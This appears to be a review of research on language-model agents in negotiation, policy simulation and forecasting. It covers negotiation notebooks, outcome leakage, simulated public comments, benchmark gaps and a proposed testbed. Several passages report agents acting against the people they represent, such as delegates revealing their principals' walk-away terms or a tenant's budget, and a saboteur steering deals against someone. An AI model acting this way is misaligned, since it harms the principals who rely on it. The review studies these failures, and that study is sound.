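An agent that follows its payoffs perfectly may be the wrong choice for a simulation meant to predict what people will do. In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, the only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. A model that always picks 0 would be useless for predicting the varied guesses people make.

*When Reasoning Models Hurt Behavioral Simulation* (Andric, 2026) describes a solver-sampler mismatch. A solver looks for the best action, while a sampler reproduces the range of things people plausibly do, including conceding late, misjudging their leverage and failing to agree.

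In Andric's experiment, five agents, including a markets authority and a financial industry council, negotiated over limits on trading. In another version, they negotiated over emergency cuts in electricity supply. They took 15 turns in total. On each turn, an agent could support the proposal, oppose it, concede, make a counter-proposal or leave. The prompt included a warning that the authority would decide anything left unresolved. Some agents ran without aid, some used the model's built-in reasoning mode, and some kept a private notebook. The notebook had five headings: the agent's own concessions, the others' concessions, the state of the talks, an assessment of the opponents and the open issues.

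The first version of the paper, from April 2026, argued that built-in reasoning made the simulation worse. A later version changes this conclusion considerably. Without the notebook, all 135 games with built-in reasoning ended without agreement, but so did 179 of the 180 games without it, so reasoning could hardly have made the outcomes worse. With the notebook, 141 of 180 games ended in agreement.

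Reasoning did change how the failures looked. GPT-5.2 made a counter-proposal on every turn of all 45 games it played. DeepSeek V3.2 agents softened their positions, formed partial coalitions and traded exemptions, but never reached an agreement. A researcher who checked only whether the conversation seemed realistic might have trusted the DeepSeek simulation.

Andric tested whether the notebook worked simply because it gave agents more room to think. Agents reached no agreements when they had notebooks with other kinds of headings or a blank page for private thoughts. Giving them a software-written summary of the concessions so far did not help either. The agents apparently had to keep track of the bargaining themselves.

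It is harder to say whether the agents were wrong to hold out. Andric also tested simple scripted negotiators in one version of the game, and one that conceded more readily as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 games, so agreement was possible. But the agents had ranked objectives and no payoffs, so nobody can calculate whether agreeing was better for them than leaving the decision to the authority. An agent that expected the authority to take its side would have had good reason to hold out.

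No people played the game either, and Andric points out that neither the notebook's near-constant compromises nor the constant deadlocks resemble human negotiations. The experiment is strong evidence that a small change in the setup can reverse the outcome. It doesn't show which setup is closest to real regulators and firms, or that better reasoning makes a model a worse stand-in for them.

### What a faithful representative would do

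An agent that sticks to its role is arguably doing its job, just as a union's negotiator is expected to represent the union. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, similarly argues that the central question is whether an agent advances the interests of its principal (the person or organisation it acts for), rather than whether it bargains like a human. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) adds that an agent facing its principal's opponent should not be in the habit of helping whoever is in the conversation.

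Agents often fail in their duties to the person they represent. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models in 1,764 consumer negotiations over matters such as refunds and bills. Depending on the model, agents succeeded without breaching those duties in 6 to 75 per cent of cases, and revealed the worst terms the person would accept in 2 to 80 per cent. In tests with scripted agents, revealing those terms in a single sentence was enough to eliminate everything the agent would have gained by negotiating. According to *Loyal Agents* (2026), even GPT-5.5 disclosed a tenant's budget and lease constraints to the other side.

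The reply is correct about what representatives owe their principals, but an agent should still respond to the payoffs when they measure what its principal gains. If a carbon tax makes polluting unprofitable, a loyal agent for a profit-seeking manufacturer should stop choosing to pollute. When the payoffs leave out something the principal values, departing from them proves little. In Manoranjan and Gaikwad's harmful scenarios, an activist whose fellow players all choose the harmful option gets the highest payoff by staying quiet, but a real campaign group might well prefer to protest at a loss.

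An experiment can distinguish an agent that is loyal to its principal from one that is insensitive to incentives only if it varies the principal's payoff, the agent's own reward and the wording of the role independently. For example, a town might send an agent to negotiate over the treatment plant, and the agent might earn a personal fee for signing. Each change in the table is large enough to alter the best choice for whoever it affects.

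| What changes | Loyal agent | Self-interested agent | Agent that follows the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The town's payoff** | Changes its choice | Does not | Does not |
| **The agent's own fee** | Does not | Changes its choice | Does not |
| **The description of the role, with the same payoffs** | Does not | Does not | Changes its choice |

The agents would also need the same stated goal in every condition, and the researchers should score each agent separately against its best response. A version without roles would show whether the model can find that response. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that a number in a prompt is a real stake only if it carries over and limits what the agent can do later. Manoranjan and Gaikwad's agents played once, so their payoffs had no later effect, whereas agents in Rehm's fishery dropped out when they ran out of savings.

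### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the persona-by-payoff experiment on the frontier models of 2026. Manoranjan and Gaikwad used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and list larger ones as untested.

The closest study of stronger models is *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which put 15 models in 1,535 dangerous situations. In one, the model is a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. The study did not compare these roles with neutral players, so it cannot isolate their effect, but it does show that models given roles behave differently from one another. In 490 scenarios where cooperating is best for the group and defecting is best for each player, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 59 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 9 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. Gemini and Grok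 would not have defected so consistently if roles pushed every model towards cooperating.

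## Do simulated policy processes match real ones?

Cobben and colleagues' models behaved so differently in the same dilemmas that they cannot all be good stand-ins for the same defence minister. To find out whether any of them is a good stand-in, researchers have to compare the simulation with what real ministers did. Many simulations of social life have never been tested this way.

### Plausibility as proof

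*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which LLM agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour. Fifteen of them relied solely on subjective evidence, and 22 used it as their main evidence. Some researchers asked people or another language model whether the agents seemed believable. Others pointed to a loose resemblance between the simulation and a known pattern, such as the formation of echo chambers. One person coded all the studies for the review, so the counts could be slightly off.

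The review proposes that a test should at minimum examine the outcome or mechanism the simulation is meant to explain, use data from people, and produce results that hold over several runs. Researchers who simulate how an algorithm changes what people share online should therefore check what the agents share, rather than whether they write realistically.

Baker and Azher (2024), in *Simulating The U.S. Senate*, evaluated their simulation by its believability. They had GPT-3.5 play six members of the Senate Intelligence Committee. GPT-3.5 also wrote the senators' profiles. Its profile of Marco Rubio described policies aimed at "advancing economic growth and strengthening America's role in the world", which would suit almost any senator. The agents held one debate about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and another about which bills the country needed. A high-school government teacher and a former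 congressional staffer then rated how believable ten runs were on a scale from 0 to 10. The average scores ranged from 6.4 to 8.1.

In the Ukraine debate, agents that had hesitated agreed to an emergency aid package after the researchers introduced intelligence that Russia was about to overrun the country. Baker and Azher see this as promising for the study of bipartisanship. But chat models tend to be agreeable, and the ratings cannot show whether the real senators would have changed their minds. The two raters' scores correlated at about 0.6, so they tended to prefer the same runs. Baker and Azher considered comparison with real outcomes outside the scope of the study, although senators' votes on aid to Ukraine are public.

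### Who gains and who loses from a policy

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is a much more demanding test, built from 1,233 laws, bills, regulations and other policy documents about AI. It reconstructs the parties from dated public records such as votes, lobbying disclosures and company filings, instead of inventing a persona for each. One case is the US rule of October 2022 that barred exports of advanced AI chips to China. For each policy, a model has to predict whether the policy will pass, which of 34 kinds of party it will affect, and whether it will help or harm each of them.

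Human annotators coded 679 cases from cited evidence. Policies from before 2024 could serve as examples or training data, and the main tests used policies from 2024 onwards.

The researchers asked for the predictions in several ways, using the same underlying information each time. In the joint version, a single call to the model covers the whole policy and every party. In the independent version, a separate call plays each party. In two other versions, the agents either read one another's answers and revise their own once, or spend three rounds choosing whom to persuade and sending messages.

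The table shows each method's macro-F1 score for predicting help or harm, the same measure as in Moghimifar and colleagues' study but on a scale from 0 to 1. Always predicting the more common answer would score 0.39.

| Model | One joint call | Independent agents | Agents with one revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

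Splitting the work among agents made the predictions worse for all three models. Three rounds of messages raised the score to 0.70, still below the joint call's 0.77. Even this partial recovery looks unreliable, because in a separate test on 20 policies, Qwen agents scored 0.735 before they communicated and none of three styles of discussion improved on that.

Le and colleagues attribute the joint call's advantage to gains and losses being relative. A rule that restricts online platforms may help consumers and regulators, and a call that covers all of them can weigh one against another. Agents asked one at a time consider only their own position, and they also overestimate how much a policy concerns them. A typical policy affected about five of the 34 kinds of party, but these agents claimed to be affected far more often than that.

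An analyst who only wants a forecast would therefore do better to ask one model one question than to simulate the politics. Moghimifar and colleagues' work on coalition talks supports this, since simulating the negotiation barely improved on plain classification.

Expanding the personas to include what each party does, wants and fears raised the score of independent GPT-3.5 agents from 0.64 to 0.70 and that of Qwen agents from 0.56 to 0.64, but lowered DeepSeek's from 0.61 to 0.45. When the prompt also included labelled examples from before 2024, all three models scored between 0.70 and 0.72. Further training on the records raised a small Qwen model's score from 0.604 to 0.716 on a different set of human-coded cases.

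What a party does about a policy proved much harder to predict than whether the policy helps or harms it. Le and colleagues took 2,466 pairs of a party and a policy and asked models to list the party's public actions, choosing from 15 types such as lobbying, suing and complying. Qwen scored 0.25 out of 1 after reading each party's record, while a program that always predicted compliance scored 0.12. In slightly more than half of the pairs, the party had taken no public action, so a simulation in which every agent responds to every bill will contain far more public action than the real process. Qwen recognised about 1 per cent of the cases of inaction when it saw ten of the party's earlier policies, and DeepSeek recognised 60 per cent.

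### Forecasts and leaked outcomes

The study measures how well a method predicts whether a policy passes using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of adopted policies and the share of failed policies predicted correctly. Always giving the same answer scores 0.5. A single language-model call scored 0.80 when given a description of the policy, and 0.89 when also given the events that led up to it.

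That result is less impressive when compared with the baseline, a program that knew only which jurisdiction a policy came from and scored 0.86. Congress, for example, enacted only 14 of the 558 AI-related bills in the official records that the researchers used, so knowing that a policy is a bill in Congress is nearly enough to predict that it will fail. On 329 US bills, where jurisdiction no longer helped in this way, models that saw only the title scored between 0.51 and 0.55. A title contains little information, so these scores may understate what the models can do. But the researchers used titles because their own summaries revealed the outcome of most US bills, which may have inflated the higher scores.

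A model's training data may also contain the outcome. If the data include news from 2024, they may include a report that a certain bill died in committee, and the model can then reproduce that result instead of forecasting it. Testing only on policies from 2024 onwards does not prevent this, because the developer had already trained the model on general text before the researchers split their policies by date.

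Le and colleagues therefore chose as their main predictor a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data supposedly end in September 2021. When they asked it about six outcomes from 2023 or later, it got four right; Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all six. Six questions are very few, and some of the answers may have been guessable, but GPT-3.5's result casts doubt on the cutoff as a safeguard. The researchers treat their highest passage score, 0.96 for a version with several agents, as contaminated.

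Leakage also makes it hard to choose a model, because the strongest current models were trained on the most recent news, and those least likely to have seen the outcomes in training are old and weak. Leakage weakens the evidence from successful matches elsewhere too, including the partial overlap between the simulated and real Flemish coalition agreements. Even a match with a general pattern is suspect because, as Larooij and Törnberg point out, models have been trained on the social science that describes these patterns.

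The cleanest solution is to record predictions before the outcome is known. Le and colleagues have set aside 68 predictions about pending measures to score after the current Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027. They could not run such a test on past policies because they found only three measures that had clearly failed since the model's cutoff. Failures take longer to show up than adoptions because a bill counts as failed only when the legislature adjourns.

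### Coalitions on the record

The agents in GPS-BENCH can also propose joint action to a named partner. A coalition forms when two agents propose to each other without seeing the other's proposal. Across 15 policies, the agents made 74 proposals, and 14 of these were reciprocated, forming seven coalitions.

One of the seven paired NVIDIA with Microsoft on a US programme that gives researchers access to computing power. Both companies did commit resources to it, worth $30 million and $20 million, but they had no deal with each other. The government organised the programme, and six firms made parallel commitments to it. The agents identified two willing contributors but missed the government's role in bringing them together, which a policy analyst would most want to know.

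It is also unclear whether seven is more than chance would produce. The agents made about five proposals per policy. If five agents each name one of the other four at random, the expected number of mutual pairs is

10 pairs × (1/4 × 1/4) = 0.625

Over 15 policies, that comes to about nine. The true number expected by chance would be lower if the agents had many more partners to choose from, so the count of coalitions means little without a random-choice baseline.

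A case study of the 2022 chip controls used 13 agents, including the US and Chinese governments, chipmakers from both countries and allied states. The agents first argued about the controls for ten rounds and rarely changed position (1 of 370 opportunities with DeepSeek, 13 of 390 with Qwen), even though American and Chinese companies both wanted looser limits. In another version, the agents could commit to joint projects. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both a US and a Chinese party. When the instructions required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both, with deals such as a jointly verified class of less powerful chips that companies could sell freely.

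Le and colleagues rightly attribute this change to the instruction. The original division into two blocs resembles what happened after 2022, but it is weak evidence that the models can predict such events, because both were trained on text that extends to about 2024. The agents' deals also don't show that the two governments would accept such terms, because the agents had been told to find a rival to work with, while real governments can refuse to make a deal.

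### Comments on proposed rules

US federal agencies generally publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and answer the significant ones before adopting a final version. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments, submitted to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. They then asked five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5, how the proposed rule in each of 558 rulemakings should change. Software split the comments into separate claims, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether a model's claim made the same point as a human one. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a person in 87 per cent of 52 blind checks.

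With a plain prompt, between 18 and 30 per cent of the models' claims matched a claim that a person had made. Most of the others concerned a topic that people had raised but made a point that nobody had. The kinds of argument differed sharply too, as these shares of all claims show:

| | Human comments (%) | GPT-5-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Arguments about procedure** | 15.7 | 60.3 |
| **Arguments from values** | 26.6 | 4.5 |
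| **Arguments from experience** | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| **Recommend modifying the proposal** | 43.8 | 85.9 |

People opposed the proposal outright in 30.4 per cent of their claims, compared with 5.1 per cent for the models. People concentrated on the parts of a rule that mattered to them and together commented on 46 per cent of its provisions, while the models' comments covered between 78 and 99 per cent.

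The models came much closer in style, with between 65 and 82 per cent of their writing habits and ways of framing an argument matching those of human commenters on the same rule. A panel like the one that rated the simulated senators might well find such comments believable, but it would be unable to tell that the opposition was missing.

Spangher and colleagues also asked the models to write as particular groups, such as labour unions or companies. This raised the share of human claims that GPT-5 covered from 37.8 to 60.4 per cent, mainly because it wrote several times as many claims. The share of its own claims that matched a human one rose only from 18.1 to 20.3 per cent. Giving it facts taken from other public comments raised that share more, to 24.7 per cent. An instruction to write as a union tells a model which side to take, but apparently doesn't supply the facts a union would know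 from the workplace.

Where a model and a person addressed the same point, four of the five models agreed most often with government commenters, and GPT-5 agreed most often with industry. Four of the five models agreed least often with labour unions. The gap was small for GPT-5, which agreed with industry 68 per cent of the time and with labour 61 per cent. It was larger for Llama-3.3-70B, which agreed with government 47 per cent of the time and with labour 26 per cent.

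An agency that used these models to anticipate the public's response would greatly underestimate resistance to its rule. Some mismatch between the models' comments and the public's is inevitable, because one person's comment would not match everyone else's either. A model's point may also be good even if no human commenter made it, and Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the human comments were correct.

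### From games to teamwork

Much of the evidence about strategic behaviour comes from games, and a model's play may not predict its behaviour elsewhere. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open models in six games, including a public-goods game, a collective-risk game and a shared resource with and without punishment. They then had teams, each made up of copies of one model, analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. Another model scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

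How models played the games was associated with their report scores, even after the researchers controlled for model size and for results on tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following. The direction varied by game and by measure. Models that made more effort in a game where the lowest effort by any player determines everyone's payoff wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete and lower in quality. Models that gave more to their group in the public-goods game wrote reports that were higher in quality but less accurate and less complete.

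Only one game gave results in the same direction on all three measures. Ten players in two groups each withdraw up to 10 tokens from a shared pool of 200 to improve their own work. Poor work by one member can ruin a group's output, and everyone receives 20 tokens if both groups produce enough. Models that withdrew more wrote worse reports, which Kumar and colleagues interpret as a benefit of conserving resources. But under the game's formula, if all players withdraw the same whole number of tokens, the best number is 6, and each player gains 14. At 5 tokens each, both groups fail and everyone loses 5. A low average withdrawal is therefore a poor measure of cooperation, because it can come from players who ruined the project by withdrawing too little.

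A model that took one standard deviation more of the shared resource without punishment had a quality score 0.651 higher, while the same increase with punishment went with a score 0.520 lower. Large, opposite effects like these often appear when two measures are so closely correlated that a statistical model cannot separate them. The analysis also treats 3,473 combinations of model and task conditions as separate observations, although only 41 models supplied the game results, and it does not control for other differences between models. The reported intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

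Kumar and colleagues claim only a predictive association, which could be useful for choosing a model to staff a research team. The association does not carry over easily to policy, because their agents shared a task and a budget, and no agent gained when another lost. No one has tested whether a model that contributes to a public good would also keep a tariff agreement.

### What a mismatch means

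A poor match is evidence against using a model as a stand-in for people, at least for the purpose tested. It is more convincing than a good match, because any leaked knowledge of the real outcome should have helped the model. The same model could still be useful for other tasks. For example, a single call to the model that sorts a policy's winners from its losers fairly well could help an analyst, even if the model cannot predict who will sue.

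Resemblance to people is the wrong standard when a model does policy work itself rather than simulating the people who do it. If a union asks GPT-5-mini to draft its comment on a safety rule, the procedural arguments that would be errors in a simulation are part of the union's actual comment, and they should be judged by whether they get the union a better rule. An argument could persuade the agency even if no person would have thought of it.

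The public record shows how agencies responded to real comments. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies took wording directly from 11 per cent of the comments matched to modified provisions and 26 per cent of those matched to new ones. But the record cannot show how an agency would have answered a comment nobody sent, or what a company would have offered to avoid a lawsuit nobody threatened. To learn how well an agent chooses between such moves, researchers need a setting in which the other side responds and the payoffs are known.

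## How much has been tested, and why not more?

Experiments in which the other side responds and the payoffs are known cover the five policy domains unevenly. In the table, "once" means a single study or design, and "not found" means that no published study turned up, though one may exist, especially in a field that uses different terms. The table covers only research papers, so it doesn't show what AI developers or government evaluation institutes have tested. "Frontier models" are the strongest models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

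| | Mixed models | Private information | Free communication | Binding rules | Human baseline | Comparison with real outcomes | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | Done | Not found | Once | Done | Done | Not found | Not found |
| **Shared resources** | Once | Once | Done | Done | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| **Voting and coalitions** | Done | Not found | Done | Done | Not found | Done | Not found |
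| **Regulation** | Once | Once | Done | Done | Not found | Done | Once |
| **Relations between states** | Done | Once | Done | Once | Done | Once | Not found |

Some of these marks are generous. The mark for mixed models in regulation comes from models reviewing share orders that another model had placed earlier. For states, the human baselines come from war games and Diplomacy, not from treaties, and the comparison with real outcomes is a loose one from the case study of chip controls. Shared resources have no strict human baseline, because people played only one round in the experiment that Borah's game is based on.

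The rows also overstate the coverage, because different studies fill different cells. The regulation row has only one empty cell, but no single study combined hidden costs, real offers and inspection. These features matter most together, because a dairy's hidden costs give it no advantage until it can bargain over a deadline.

Agents have communicated freely and operated under binding rules in all five domains, but no domain has more than one design with private information, and only one domain has a test of frontier models. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models that developers have since replaced, in games where every agent could see the others' payoffs.

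### A review of 1,304 papers

In the broadest count of tests for government work, *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (January 2026), Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues reviewed 1,304 papers on benchmarks for LLM agents and found none that met all of their criteria.

They drew six criteria from research on public administration and automation. A benchmark should link its tasks into a process, so that later steps depend on earlier ones. The tasks should be realistic and should either occur in the public sector or fall under the same legal and procedural requirements. The benchmark should also report performance, running cost, and fairness between groups of people.

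The researchers searched a preprint server and the proceedings of several conferences for the words "LLM", "Benchmark" and "Agent". A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then labelled the papers. To check and improve its labels, the researchers labelled 54 papers by hand, with two people reading each. Of the 640 papers in the final count, 518 concerned agents. Of those, 308 had realistic tasks, 94 also linked those tasks into a process, and 8 were also specific to the public sector. Those eight covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security, and none reported both cost and fairness.

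The final count of zero is less informative than it sounds, because only one of the 518 papers, whatever its subject, reported both cost and fairness, so at most one benchmark could have met every criterion. The count of eight is more informative but also uncertain. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that their conclusion is safe because the human readers were generally stricter than the model. The readers were stricter about linked tasks, which they found in 8.8 per cent of papers and the model found in 27.3 per cent. But they judged 23.5 per cent of papers relevant to the public sector, compared with the model's 15.2 per cent, so the model may have missed some relevant papers.

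None of the six criteria requires a second party with its own interests. A benchmark in which an agent processes permits for sewage plants could meet all six, while one in which two towns bargain over a fine would fail if it left out the cost of running the agents. The review is therefore good evidence that benchmarks for government work are scarce, but it did not count tests of strategic behaviour. Many of those tests are single experiments that a search for benchmarks would miss.

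### What researchers tested instead

Surveys of the field show effort going to areas other than public policy. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorts representative benchmarks into general tests, data science, software engineering, finance, and planning and robotics, with no category for public policy. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) names medical diagnosis, logistics and financial market analysis as the important applications.

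Studies of strategic behaviour have mostly used small classic games. According to *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025), much of the work concerns static two-player games, and fewer studies involve more players. Sun and colleagues describe a benchmark of 144 games in which two players each choose between two actions. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) calls settings in which many agents depend on many others "empirically underexplored". *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (August 2026) still gave two-by-two games and rock-paper-scissors as typical tests.

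Comparisons with people follow the same pattern. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, lists fifteen studies that compare language models with human players, grouped under bargaining, cooperation, coordination and auctions. One includes a public-goods game, and none covers voting, coalitions or regulation. The list is incomplete, since it omits *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Teo also found no comparison of models and people in Tullock contests, where each side spends money to win a prize and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. This gap matters for policy because economists use these contests to model lobbying.

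Policy-like games appear in the surveys, but usually under other headings. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues discusses GovSim under social role-play, near a simulation of prisoners and guards. It also covers a game in which agents compete for scarce water over many rounds, and MAgIC, a set of bluffing games and dilemmas that includes public goods and cost sharing. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* groups games by whether they are based on choices or on communication. A survey organised this way has no policy category, so the missing label makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is.

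### Obstacles and causes

Rystrøm and colleagues hypothesize that benchmark designers follow technical "paths of least resistance", meaning the conventions of computer science and whatever data is available. This fits public goods and fisheries, where economists had already published games, payoffs and results from human players. It does not explain why the Baron-Ferejohn game, which is equally well documented, has apparently not been tested with language-model agents.

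The literature documents several obstacles to policy tests, but that doesn't establish that they deterred researchers. One obstacle is that bargaining often has no agreed right answer. A computer can mark a programming task by running the code, but some games in the literature lack well-defined equilibria, and *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* notes that this makes strategic decisions hard to evaluate systematically.

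Even in a game with a known equilibrium, defection is ambiguous. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the agent may be bad at coordinating or may have calculated that defecting is to its advantage. Researchers can remove the ambiguity by giving all players the same goal, so that none has a reason to defect. In Hanabi, a card game of this kind, players must work out what their partners know. The best LLM agent in one benchmark, built on the older GPT-4 Turbo, reached only about half the maximum score, which shows a lack of ability. Such games appeal to researchers for this reason, but they leave out the conflict of interest that makes a setting political. Experiments by Huynh and colleagues and by Ali show that the ambiguity can also be avoided in some policy games.

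Real parties also rarely state their payoffs. A union that reveals the smallest pay rise it would accept is unlikely to get a larger one. A coalition agreement records what the parties settled for but not what each would have accepted. Better records exist for commerce, and *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* describes a bargaining benchmark built on real price data, with separate evaluations for buyers and sellers. Missing payoffs make it hard to check a simulation against real negotiations, but they are a weaker reason not to run an experiment, because researchers can invent payoffs, as Ali did, or adapt them from a teaching exercise, as Abdelnabi and colleagues did.

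Cost grows quickly when agents talk. Suppose n agents each write one message of m tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) in each of T rounds, and every agent rereads all earlier rounds before it writes. Over the whole game, the agents read

m × n² × T(T − 1)/2 tokens

If each agent rereads every message from earlier rounds, six agents writing 100-token messages for ten rounds will read 162,000 tokens in total. Sixty agents will read 16.2 million. Programs written in advance, like those in Willis and colleagues' study, avoid this token use but cannot hold a conversation.

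Cost may well explain why researchers use small groups and cheap models. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* used three agents, which it describes as the smallest group in which coalition-like behaviour can arise. But cost cannot explain why some domains have so few tests. The collective-risk games of Huynh and colleagues required roughly 187,000 decisions by language models. That many decisions would cover more than 46,000 rounds of a three-member Baron-Ferejohn committee, which needs one proposal and three votes per round.

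Another problem is that an agent's result in a negotiation depends partly on the agents in the other seats, while a benchmark is easiest to use when it gives each model one score. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* cites work from 2024 in which even strong models had trouble adapting when their opponent changed. Five models can fill six identical seats in 210 ways, or 15,625 if each seat has its own role, such as regulator, firm or union. Self-play, in which the same model fills every seat, reduces this to five.

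Multi-agent results are also hard to reproduce and explain. According to van Duijn and colleagues, a small variation in one agent's output can spread through the rest of the interaction. When a group does better than a single model, the cause may be the collaboration, the rules for taking turns, the wording of the roles or the extra computation. These well-documented difficulties help explain why so many studies use self-play. They are less helpful in explaining why policy is neglected, because researchers often study ordinary bargaining games, which have the same difficulties.

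Political sensitivity is a more speculative explanation for the limited testing. It has not stopped academic work, since researchers have simulated named US senators, Flemish parties and the American and Chinese governments. But a university or company might not want to publish a simulation in which a named party betrays its voters, and sensitivity could matter more to companies that sell models to governments.

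Developers' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company tests for, may also draw effort towards risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. This too is conjecture, since a company can run tests that its framework does not require, such as a test of treaty negotiation. The system cards that developers publish with new models, and the reports of government evaluation institutes, would be better evidence of what has actually been tested.

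### Are general games enough?

The shortage would matter little if general games already captured everything that makes policy hard. The two towns face the same dilemma whether the prompt mentions sewage or calls the choices A and B. The ultimatum game, which *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes as a standard testbed, includes a simple veto. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. General tests also cover many kinds of games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses 38 games in eight categories, including four-player public-goods games with three rates of return.

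These games can reveal basic weaknesses with little effort. An agent that cannot find its best response in a two-by-two payoff table is unlikely to find it in a parliament. But a two-player game cannot show how agents compete for a place in a winning coalition, because there is no third player for two to outvote.

Behaviour in a plain game can also be a poor guide to behaviour in a political one. GPT-5.2 consistently defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single-shot dilemmas, but it cooperated more than half the time in similar dilemmas that Cobben and colleagues set in dangerous situations. The two studies gave different instructions, so the political setting may not explain the difference.

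A model that scores well on one skill may not score well on another. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models in MAgIC generally scored high on judgement, rationality and cooperation, but nearly all scored low on coordination. They also report that models that did well on written tests of social reasoning did not necessarily succeed in SOTOPIA, an environment where agents act out social situations, some with conflicting goals. The models in both studies are now old, so these results don't prove that the problem persists, but they are a reason to test whether skills carry over in newer models.

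Teo gives a more formal version of the worry that models know classic games from textbooks. On this account, a person's choice is the textbook solution plus a systematic deviation caused by limited powers of calculation:

y_human = y_strategic + δ

Retrieving y_strategic directly cannot fully explain how language models play familiar games. If it did, their δ would be close to zero. But in Teo's table, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 per cent for people, although the textbook solution is never to cooperate. The possibility of recall still limits what correct play in a classic game can predict about an unfamiliar negotiation.

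The direct way to settle the dispute is to test the same models on both kinds of game and check whether their general scores predict how they play the policy games. Kumar and colleagues have made a similar comparison, but so far only for scientific teamwork, and their results were mixed.

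## What would a testbed need to contain?

To find out whether general games predict behaviour in policy games, researchers need policy games that many models can play under the same rules. Most studies build their own game, so a difference between two studies' results may come from the models, the prompts or the rules. A testbed is a reusable environment with fixed rules, roles and measures. Most of the features it should have would address weaknesses in earlier experiments.

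| Weakness in earlier work | What a testbed needs |
|---|---|
| A language model decided the outcomes in Wang and colleagues' legal system | Institutional rules that run as code |
| Ali's committees could see everyone's payoffs | Private information |
| Chupilkin's agents attacked less in games with messages, even before they had read any | Separate, dated records of messages and binding acts |
| Bribes and honest service had no payoffs in the governments of Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru | Payoffs, or recorded outcomes that anyone can check |
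| When language models fill every seat, the best response is hard to compute | Scripted partners, as in the collective-risk study |
| One Qwen agent ruined most groups of Gemini agents that had always succeeded by themselves | Mixed groups |
| Rewording a persona cut GPT-5.2's cooperation from 98.2 to 23.0 per cent | Several wordings of each prompt |
| No people played Andric's negotiation | Human baselines |
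| Mistral-Small succeeded in 80 per cent of games about one building project and none about another | Withheld scenarios |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues' groups reached deals that left a saboteur's target worse off | Measures of deception, collusion, broken promises and harm to outsiders |

When rules run as code, a program counts the votes, applies the fine and draws the court's verdict, much as software carried out the signed agreements in Kong and colleagues' trade game. A language model can describe the result to the agents but can't change it. Developers can't see withheld scenarios before the test, so they can't tune an agent to them. Human baselines are probably the most expensive item, but they are often unnecessary for tests of a model's own behaviour.

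### A regulator, a firm and a court

A small example shows how these parts fit together. Suppose a regulator and a firm negotiate over how many units of emissions the firm will cut. Each unit cut is worth 5 to the regulator and costs the firm either 2 or 4, and only the firm knows which. If they fail to agree, they go to court, where the judge is equally likely to order a cut of 30 units or no cut, and each side pays 10 in legal costs.

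In court, the regulator can expect to gain 1/2 × 30 × 5 − 10 = 65. A low-cost firm can expect to lose 1/2 × 30 × 2 + 10 = 40, so it should accept any cut up to 20 units, which would also cost it 40. A high-cost firm can expect to lose 70 and should accept a cut of up to 17.5 units.

| | Regulator | Low-cost firm | High-cost firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut of 17 | 85 | −34 | −68 |
| Cut of 19 | 95 | −38 | −76 |
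| Court, on average | 65 | −40 | −70 |

The regulator makes one final offer, of either 17 or 19 units. Let q be the probability that the firm's cost is low. Both kinds of firm accept 17, which gives the regulator 85 for certain. Only a low-cost firm accepts 19, so that offer is worth

95q + 65(1 − q) = 65 + 30q

This is more than 85 only if q is greater than 2/3.

The firm can now state its cost before the regulator makes the offer. If a false claim of high cost brings an offer of 17 instead of 19, a low-cost firm pays 34 instead of 38 and gains 4, while the regulator loses 10. A high-cost firm also prefers 17, because it would otherwise go to court. Both kinds of firm therefore want the regulator to believe their costs are high. If they all say so, the claim contains no information, and the regulator should ignore it and rely on q.

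Agents that run on language models may not all lie, however. Suppose q is 0.8, high-cost firms always tell the truth, and a share f of low-cost firms claim to have high costs. A regulator that believes every claim gets 95 from honest low-cost firms and 85 from all the others, which averages

0.8 × (95 − 10f) + 0.2 × 85 = 93 − 8f

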